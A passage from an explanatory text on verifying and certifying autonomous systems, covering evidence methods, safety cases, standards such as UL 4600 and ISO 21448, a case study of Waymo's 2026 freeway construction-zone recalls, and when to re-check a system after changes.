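| Is there any plan at all? | A planner, or a certified proof that none exists | Minutes to hours, sometimes without an answer | An overly strict model excludes a plan that would work |
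| Can anything the model allows break a rule? | Model checking or theorem proving | Seconds to hours of computing, and often weeks of modelling | The model leaves out something that really happens |
| Under which conditions does it fail? | Guided search in simulation | Tens to thousands of runs | The search misses an isolated failure, or finds one that could never occur |
| How often does it fail? | Random or importance sampling, or probabilistic model checking | With random sampling, 299 clean runs to show a rate below 1% | Situations occur more or less often than in reality |
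| Does the real code work? | Closed-loop simulation with that code | About 69 seconds per run for BERT 2 | Simplified physics, sensors or timing |
| Does the real machine work? | Physical trials | About a day for 25 runs at GoMentum | Too few trials, in favourable conditions |

### From evidence to a decision

The decision to deploy depends on the standard as well as the evidence. BERT 2's 88% meets the laboratory standard but not the factory standard. The hospital therefore has to set its limits before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose limits the robot already meets.

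A single success rate can also hide how much the failures differ in harm. In ten of BERT 2's 12 physical failures, the robot kept hold of the object, which causes a delay. In the other two it dropped the object, which could injure someone if the object were heavy. A hospital might accept late deliveries on one trip in 50 but accept collisions on far fewer trips.

Engineers often organise such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. The hospital's main claim might be that the robot can deliver medicine on two named floors without unacceptable risk. One smaller claim would be that the robot never gets stranded with an empty battery. The evidence would include the proof for starting at 67% charge, the energy measurements that justify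 the 20% allowance, and records showing that the robot does not leave its dock below that starting charge.

Webster and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends separating the safety argument from a *confidence argument*, which gives the reasons for trusting the evidence. BERT 2's first rule shows why this helps. A safety argument could cite a formal result of "always holds" and 53 passes out of 53 tests. A confidence argument would fail because it could not show how those tests represent people who are not ready.

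If the hospital lets the robot break a proved rule on at most 1% of trips, the earlier upper bound of 1.7% is too high for approval, but the robot's actual rate could still be within the limit. The hospital could collect more measurements, or start with a claim limited to deliveries on one floor at quiet times with a porter nearby.

### What standards ask for

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes regulations, which an authority sets, from standards, which usually come from panels of experts and give guidance on showing compliance. It found that most existing standards said little about autonomy or uncertainty, and that engineers could not yet turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool can check.

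UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The standard lists topics that the safety case has to address but does not prescribe a test distance or a pass mark. It also calls for developers to choose measurements that would show, after release, if a claim in the safety case was wrong.

ISO 21448 deals with harm that can occur when nothing is broken, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a person in dark clothes. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safe, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

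ISO 34502 describes a process for evaluating automated driving with scenarios. Developers derive critical scenarios from problems in perception, the behaviour of surrounding traffic and vehicle control. The goal is to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable harm, so developers do not have to prevent crashes that no competent driver could avoid.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations has published guidelines for validating automated driving systems, and its work on a binding regulation builds on them. The guidelines combine simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and reports after release. Manufacturers that rely on simulation must show that their simulator is credible for the purpose, partly by comparing its results with physical tests. BERT 2's first simulator would have failed such a comparison, because its drop rate was 20%, against 3% in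 physical tests.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another had tried to bypass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

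Construction on freeways was a known difficulty. California had allowed Waymo to use highways in parts of the state since March 2024. The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* reports that the regulator cited the company's attention to evaluating and improving its technology and safety practices. Freeway rides for the public began in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a Waymo engineering director mentioned at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

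The first recorded entries into construction zones came five months later. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June.

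*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed the conditions in which the cars could operate on 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, but three more cars entered a closure on 9 November. None of these 11 incidents caused a collision or injury. Waymo later stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and is still working on a lasting fix.

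The June recall report describes what the software did wrong and what Waymo changed, but not how Waymo tested the new version before the cars returned to freeways. The later failures have at least two possible explanations. The tests may have left out closures like those in the autumn, in which case Waymo needs more scenarios. Or the software may have passed tests that included them, in which case the simulator or the track tests were misleading. By the summer, construction closures in general were a known condition.

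The rule is easy to write as G ¬in_closed_lane, but a closed lane is hard to recognise because cones, patrol cars or work vehicles may mark it in many different ways. A proof about the car's decisions would not cover this recognition. Conflicting rules may also have contributed to the May incidents, since the recall report says the software had sometimes given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Schwammberger and colleagues propose testing for this kind of conflict.

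Waymo's safety statistics could not show how safely its cars drive through freeway construction zones, because its mileage analysis leaves out freeways and measures crashes. A car can endanger construction workers without hitting anyone. A failure rate also cannot be calculated from the 11 incidents without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

The DMV will review the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need to test them on about 3,000 representative closures with no entries. Test drives are unlikely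 to encounter that many, so much of the evidence would probably have to come from simulation, and Waymo would have to show that its simulated closures resemble real ones.

A second recall, filed on the same day as the one for closed lanes, involves a failure that a formal model could have exposed. In May, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer's hand signal at an intersection. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. After a stop signal, the car must not move until it receives a signal to go. A model checker can find the sequence that breaks this rule if the model allows the officer to disappear from view; otherwise, the same software passes. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

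### When to check again

Evidence about one version of a system in one place rarely becomes entirely worthless after a change. The engineers have to work out which parts still apply:

| Change | What may still apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A different plan | Models, simulator and measured figures | Validation, and any proof or test about the old plan |
| A new or changed rule | Models, simulator and stored traces | The proof, and the scoring of stored traces with the new formula |
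| New control software | Proofs about the plan, if the software still follows it | Closed-loop tests and failure rates |
| A retrained perception network | Proofs of what the robot does after it detects something | Detection rates, then tests of the whole system |
| A new battery, brakes or wheels | Proofs that allow for a range of values, if the new ones lie within it | Measurements and some physical trials |
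| A new building or operating area | Proofs whose assumptions still hold there | The list of assumptions, the scenarios and their frequencies |

Stored traces save work only if the new rule does not change the robot's behaviour. If the hospital lowers the robot's speed limit, a program can find every stored trace in which the robot exceeded the new limit, but those traces do not show how the slower robot will behave.

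A repair needs its own check. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, yet most of the violations that federal investigators are examining happened after the update. Restrictions need checking too, as the three closed-lane entries on 9 November show. Before relying on a rule meant to keep its robot out of a corridor, the hospital should test whether the robot can still end up there, for example after turning back from a closed door.

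Regulators may require a new approval when the operating area grows. The DMV approved a larger area for Waymo on 21 November 2025, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo then asked a second regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan for this expansion (*Advice Letter 0004*, 2026). The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved the plan with effect from 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision.

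Some changes in a vehicle's surroundings happen too quickly for the vehicle to be approved again first. According to Sierra Daily News, California's updated rules let emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless vehicles must stay out of, or leave if already inside. Since developers cannot check each possible zone in advance, they can instead check that the vehicle obeys the restrictions for a zone of any shape, including one that appears around it or blocks its only way out.

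Other changes happen unannounced. Batteries wear out, a ward changes its visiting hours, or a new cleaning contractor leaves the floors wetter. A runtime monitor can detect some of these changes, but a gradual change may stay within the limits on every trip. The hospital should compare its trip records with the assumed figures every few months. If average energy use has risen from the predicted 34 points to 38, the robot still obeys the battery rule, but the increase has used more than half of the 20% allowance before anything unusual happens.
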